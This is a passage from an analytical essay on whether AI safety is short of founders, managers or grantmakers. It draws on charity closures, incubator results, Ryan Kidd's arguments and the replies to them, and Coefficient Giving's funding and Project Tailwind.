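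The two sides disagree less if they separate the risk of achieving nothing from the risk of doing damage. A researcher who spends two years on a tool with a 90% chance of being useless is taking a large risk of achieving nothing but almost no risk of doing damage. People in AI safety can encourage that sort of boldness and still be strict about projects that could harm other people's work.

### When to stop

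Even a well-run charity that harms nobody directly can use money and staff that would do more good elsewhere. Sarah Eustis-Guthrie and Ben Williamson closed the Maternal Health Initiative for this reason, as Eustis-Guthrie explained in an interview (*Sarah Eustis-Guthrie on why she shut down her charity*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The charity trained health workers in Ghana to advise women about contraception in the year after a birth, when another pregnancy is riskier. The founders first estimated that it could provide an extra year of healthy life for about $70, which would have put it among the most cost-effective health charities.

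They had doubts within months. On an early trip to Accra they noticed how easily women could already get contraception. They decided that only a real programme could settle the question and agreed to look again in a year. Their pilot led to more counselling, but the evidence on contraceptive use was mixed. They also found that two of three studies of similar programmes showed no effect on pregnancies. One likely reason is that many new mothers are breastfeeding or abstaining from sex, so they are unlikely to conceive anyway. In one part of the pilot, 96% of the women surveyed at the start were abstinent.

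The founders considered switching to another programme, but saw no option where their experience gave them a clear advantage. In January 2024, after about a year and a half, they decided to close. In Devex's *The case against funding postpartum family planning*, one of them wrote that they did so "not because we lack funding" but because the work wasn't valuable enough to justify the cost.

Their decision to close was right if the money and the founders' time could do more good elsewhere, even if the programme helped some women. Eustis-Guthrie believed her donors could have funded her friends' promising charities instead. The case for closing would have been weaker if the money had come from a donor who would otherwise have spent it on something worse.

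The early signs of success that 80,000 Hours suggests would not have revealed this problem. It thinks a young organisation is probably doing reasonably well if its finances are sound, it has had no clear disasters and it attracts good people. The Maternal Health Initiative had money and a strong team, but its programme didn't do enough good. Eustis-Guthrie recommends setting dates in advance to review the assumptions behind the work, which also lets founders put their doubts aside between reviews.

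A charity can stop a programme without closing. New Incentives, which Rodriguez and Harris also discussed with Eustis-Guthrie, first worked on cash payments to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children, then switched to payments that encourage vaccination. A randomised trial of the new programme went well, and the charity now has more than 3,000 staff in Nigeria. Closing her own charity was hard on Eustis-Guthrie, who felt like a failure and was still looking for work after four months. But many people admired the decision, and it damaged her reputation less than she had feared.

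AI safety organisations can set similar review dates, though they will seldom have evidence as clear as a count of pregnancies. A charity that trains AI safety researchers could write down how many graduates it expects to take safety jobs they wouldn't otherwise have found. After a year it could check the number with the graduates and their employers. If most would have found those jobs anyway, the founders should change the programme or close it, even if donors are happy to keep funding it.

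## Does AI safety lack founders?

Whether AI safety needs more founders depends on the field's bottleneck, the input whose increase would raise its output most. There are at least five candidates: money, ideas, founders, senior managers who can run growing organisations, and grantmakers, who decide which projects a donor supports.

An input can be scarce without being the bottleneck. Suppose a field has enough money for 50 new organisations a year and 40 good ideas for them. Its grantmakers can assess 20 proposals, but there are only 10 capable founders, so the field gets 10 new organisations. An eleventh founder would add another organisation, but an extra grantmaker who only assessed proposals would not. If that grantmaker instead persuaded three suitable people to become founders that year, hiring the grantmaker would help more than finding one more founder. So people who agree on how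 scarce founders are can still disagree about whom the field should recruit.

### What an early incubator found

80,000 Hours' founding review links to an article on the bottlenecks to "entrepreneurship within longtermism", which appears to be *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* by Kagan, Leung and Clifford (2021). Longtermists give great weight to people who will live far in the future, and many of them work on AI safety. From April 2020 to May 2021, Kagan and her colleagues spent about $300,000 trying several ways to help people start longtermist organisations.

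Willing people were easy to find, but few had the right experience. More than 250 people answered a survey, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. Ten people joined a part-time fellowship, after which five groups applied for up to $100,000 each. Funders made offers to three groups, but only one person took the money.

Good ideas were scarce too. The team picked 15 promising ones, found a respected adviser for each and approached 50 possible founders, about a quarter of whom applied. Only one idea reached the stage where an adviser assessed candidates. The others stalled because advisers lost enthusiasm, or because the idea needed more work or support than the team could give. The pilot ran out of ideas before it ran out of applicants, though Kagan and colleagues concluded that talent was likely to be a significant bottleneck.

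A commenter, An1lam, objected that the project had never been very entrepreneurial and that readers would get the wrong idea about the bottlenecks. The objection has some merit, since the fellows worked about 16 hours a week and the one grant that went ahead was for $53,000 over six months. Someone who had already built a large company would probably not have applied, so the project is weak evidence of how many such people would apply for a bigger offer.

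### Kidd's case for founders

Four years later Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives founders and field-builders too little respect and support. Field-builders bring people, training and money into a field instead of doing its research. Kidd is both a founder and a field-builder, and acknowledges an "obvious" conflict of interest. He also calls the post "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like".

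Kidd's main figures come from MATS. Applications from would-be mentors are growing by 50% a year and applications from would-be researchers are growing faster, but the number of working researchers is growing by only 25% a year. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At the present rate it would become about six times larger. Tenfold growth would require 33% a year, and hundredfold growth 78%. He thinks training programmes and founders are the main constraints.

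These figures show that more people want to enter AI safety than get in, but not why. More founders would help if able people had nowhere to work. They would help much less if organisations lacked experienced staff to supervise newcomers. MATS Research found this shortage when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, in a study that Kidd himself helped to guide. Interviewees said that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, even when there is money to hire more. A new organisation also needs supervisors, so it eases the shortage only if its founder brings in senior people from outside the field.

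Kidd thinks AI safety lacks founders partly because research jobs in the field tend to offer more status, higher pay, and better access to offices and advisers. He also suspects that the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI seldom enjoy launching companies. He complained that the 80,000 Hours podcast rarely features founders outside research-heavy roles, and that 80,000 Hours' review of founding "feels like a stub". He wanted funders to call explicitly for new organisations and give examples of what they would support, which Coefficient Giving did ten months later.

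Many of the successful founders Kidd lists are researchers, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. He takes this as a sign that the field reserves its respect for research, but it could equally mean that people need to understand the research to run a good AI safety organisation.

### Could existing organisations absorb the talent?

Kidd's main critic in the discussion under the post, who had long experience of choosing grantees, took the second view. The critic agreed that many more people should found organisations but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. If the aim is only to make the field bigger, the critic argued, people can join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the research group FAR, which can hire many talented people. The critic also thought that growth at many of these places would be bad for the world. Kidd answered that a great founder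 would do more for the field by starting a research organisation or a training programme than by joining one of these places.

The critic is probably right about numbers, because large AI companies can hire faster than a new charity can. But an AI company's own staff can't provide an independent check on its safety claims, so a shortage of outside checkers does call for new organisations or bigger independent ones. Another commenter similarly argued that people should found organisations to work on problems everyone else has missed, not start a fifth company to test AI models. Kidd replied that three or four decent-sized testing organisations were very few for so many models and kinds of risk.

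The critic's deeper worry was about judgement. An AI safety charity has no customers to correct its mistakes, so its founder needs a well-developed view of the whole problem. The critic wanted would-be founders to show this by publishing their thinking, or to spend a long time under a mentor who had done so. Otherwise, the critic expected young people who start something in "AI safety" to end up selling AI companies simulated tasks for training their models. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within a year or two.

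### Would faster growth dilute the field?

Kidd also wrote that he didn't really understand the fear that rapid growth would lower the field's quality. He argued that if weaker people apply, funders and training programmes can keep their standards high. The critic answered that some rejected applicants will resent the people who turned them down, and others will learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, which makes it harder to tell good applicants from bad ones.

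An invented example shows why high standards may not be enough. Suppose 100 strong and 900 weak applicants want 170 places, and the programme's tests pass 80% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones. Then 170 people pass, and 47% of them are strong. If the programme becomes famous and attracts another 4,000 weak applicants, 570 people pass, and only 14% of them are strong. If it fills its 170 places at random from those who pass, its acceptance rate falls from 17% to 3.4%, but its intake is much weaker. If the tests passed only 1% of weak applicants, 62% of those who passed would be strong even in the larger pool. Kidd's confidence is justified only if selectors can distinguish strong applicants from weak ones that well.

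The two argued over whether this had already happened at MATS. Kidd said its standard had risen with every programme for four years. The critic was astonished, and said that the typical participant had obviously got worse and that half the participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved. The critic objected that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the selection, and suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted plain machine learning skill. One person who had attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes guessed that quality had slipped a little, although the earlier group also had more very weak members.

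Kidd and the critic may both be right, because they value different abilities. Kidd accepts that participants now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, and he thinks this is good. It may well be good for producing researchers. But a founder has to decide which problem to work on, so a programme can turn out better researchers every year without turning out more people who could run an AI safety organisation. Still, MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have started AI safety organisations, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of writing about hiring in the field. That figure doesn't measure how good the organisations are.

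### How much money is there?

Money has grown far faster than the number of researchers. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its work on both subjects gives these figures for technical AI safety, security and field-building:

| Year | Amount committed |
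|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) |

In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of the previous year. Much larger sums may follow as shareholders in AI companies give away their shares. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discussed this in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. On one estimate, public offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to about $40 billion of giving a year across all causes.

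Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. Much of the new money is also going to established organisations. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Grants like these create more work for experienced managers without requiring new founders.

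### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving was already looking for founders in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI governance and policy, wrote that it and other funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted to see. His examples in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) included technology to verify international AI treaties and a stronger system for reporting AI incidents. His team had therefore begun to work out what organisation could fill a gap, then look for someone to run it.

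In September 2026 the foundation made this search public by launching Project Tailwind. Coefficient Giving says in its appeal that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress" and that "institutions need founders". It is paying a bounty to people who refer successful founders, running a programme of talent scouts and holding pitch days with other organisations. New teams without results can get $200,000 to $2 million, and those with early results can ask for $2 million to $20 million. The smallest of these grants is nearly four times the one that Kagan's fellow accepted in 2021.

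Max Nadeau, who works on technical AI safety at the foundation, discussed the search in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Max Nadeau on recruiting founders for a new wave of AI safety nonprofits*. The foundation has a list of dozens of organisations it would like someone to start. Nadeau most wants people to assess AI companies' safety claims independently, work out how to align far more powerful systems and build tools for the whole field. According to 80,000 Hours' account of the interview, founders who can explain convincingly how their work would reduce the risk of catastrophe are the hardest to find. Good research only helps if someone uses it, changes a decision because of it or adopts the safeguards it makes possible.

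On this account, the shortage of founders is hard to separate from the shortage of ideas. A founder who picks "assess AI companies' safety claims" from a list still has to work out how to get access to the models, who will read the assessments and why a company would change anything as a result. Kagan's team had the same problem in 2021, when there were many lists but few ideas developed enough to start on.

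Funding for exceptional organisations has no fixed upper limit. Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research centre led by Geoffrey Irving. That would pay for 80 new teams at the top of Tailwind's starting range. Irving had been a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and he plans to pursue several neglected lines of research at once. The foundation also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, only 12 days after their first conversation. The money is for an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety.

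These grants show that the foundation will pay a great deal for founders with outstanding records, which few people have. The grants are much weaker evidence that AI safety is short of founders in general, or that a capable 28-year-old with a sensible plan would be hard to replace.

### The case for managers and grantmakers

80,000 Hours has since published reviews of two other careers that it describes as bottlenecks. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that two surveys of AI safety organisations, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, found that senior managers and operations leaders were the hardest people to find. The roles included chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme manager. One nonprofit plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, which it can't do well unless someone knows how to hire and manage the new staff.

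The 80,000 Hours survey is probably the one that Barnes (2025) describes in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. Barnes and Benjamin Todd questioned 38 people who run leading organisations. They said it was hard to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Barnes doesn't say how many respondents mentioned each, so the survey can't show how much worse the shortage of managers is than the others. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many general management and operations jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but hardly any of them meet the employer's expectations.

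Grantmakers may be scarcer still. Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main thing limiting its impact, and 80,000 Hours has heard the same from other major funders. Muehlhauser made the fullest case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expects a new AI grantmaker at the foundation to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. When the foundation fails to hire one, he says, that money usually sits unused for another year. He accepts that founders are "another bottleneck" but thinks grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time looking. He says much of his team's success came from finding founders outside its usual circles.

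Readers of Muehlhauser's post were sceptical. One named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why a funder with money to spare needed more staff to give it to them. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other donors, some uses of money fall below the bar, and some requests are waiting for someone to review them. Another reader estimated that there were about 50 grantmakers for 1,400 people in AI safety, or one for every 28, and said this didn't look like a shortage. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought 1,400 was too low and said grantmakers should be compared with everyone who could work on AI safety if they had funding. That is a better comparison, but nobody knows how many such people there are.

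Funders can also ease this shortage without hiring anyone. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and only one person besides the investigating grantmaker now has to agree to a typical grant. Simplifying the process can't produce more founders in the same way. If faster decisions clear the queue of good proposals, the supply of founders will matter more than it does now.

Nearly everyone who identifies a shortage is also recruiting to fill it. Muehlhauser's post about grantmakers advertised grantmaking jobs, Project Tailwind is an appeal for founders, and Kidd runs a programme that trains people for the field. 80,000 Hours gives scaling organisations and grantmaking the same "Recommended" verdict as founding. All of them are well placed to see what their own part of the field lacks, but none has compared the value of one more founder with that of one more manager or grantmaker.

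### Can surveys detect missing founders?

The surveys that ranked managers first could easily have missed a shortage of founders. Organisations that don't exist yet have no hiring managers to survey, and existing employers don't advertise for people to found something else. Employers might say their biggest problem was finding a chief of staff even if AI safety needed 50 more founders.

MATS Research avoided part of this problem by interviewing funders as well as employers. Its interviewees stressed the lack of senior researchers, but most of the technical organisations also expected "Connectors", people who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years because AI would be doing more of the routine experiments. According to MATS Research, most organisations begin with one Connector, and everyone else develops that person's ideas. So these employers seem to expect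 a growing need for people who resemble founders, even if they would prefer to hire them.

The shortage of managers is some evidence of a shortage of founders, because the same people can often do both jobs. 80,000 Hours says that someone who has helped an organisation grow and understands AI safety well may also be suited to founding one. It suggests that such people should talk to experts and read funders' calls for proposals, then form their own view of where the gaps are. If an existing organisation could do the work and lacks only a good manager, joining it will usually achieve more, and sooner. A new organisation makes more sense for something like independent checks on AI companies, where there are few existing groups and the work needs to be separate from the companies.

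Funders' records would be much better evidence than surveys of employers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports plenty of anecdotes about how hard it is to find founders and leaders, but no systematic data that could confirm or refute this. Coefficient Giving could supply some by publishing how many people apply to Project Tailwind and why it rejects them. If it rejects most applicants because they aren't strong enough founders, while projects on its list still lack leaders, that would be strong evidence of a founder bottleneck. If good proposals wait months for an answer, the foundation needs grantmakers more than founders.
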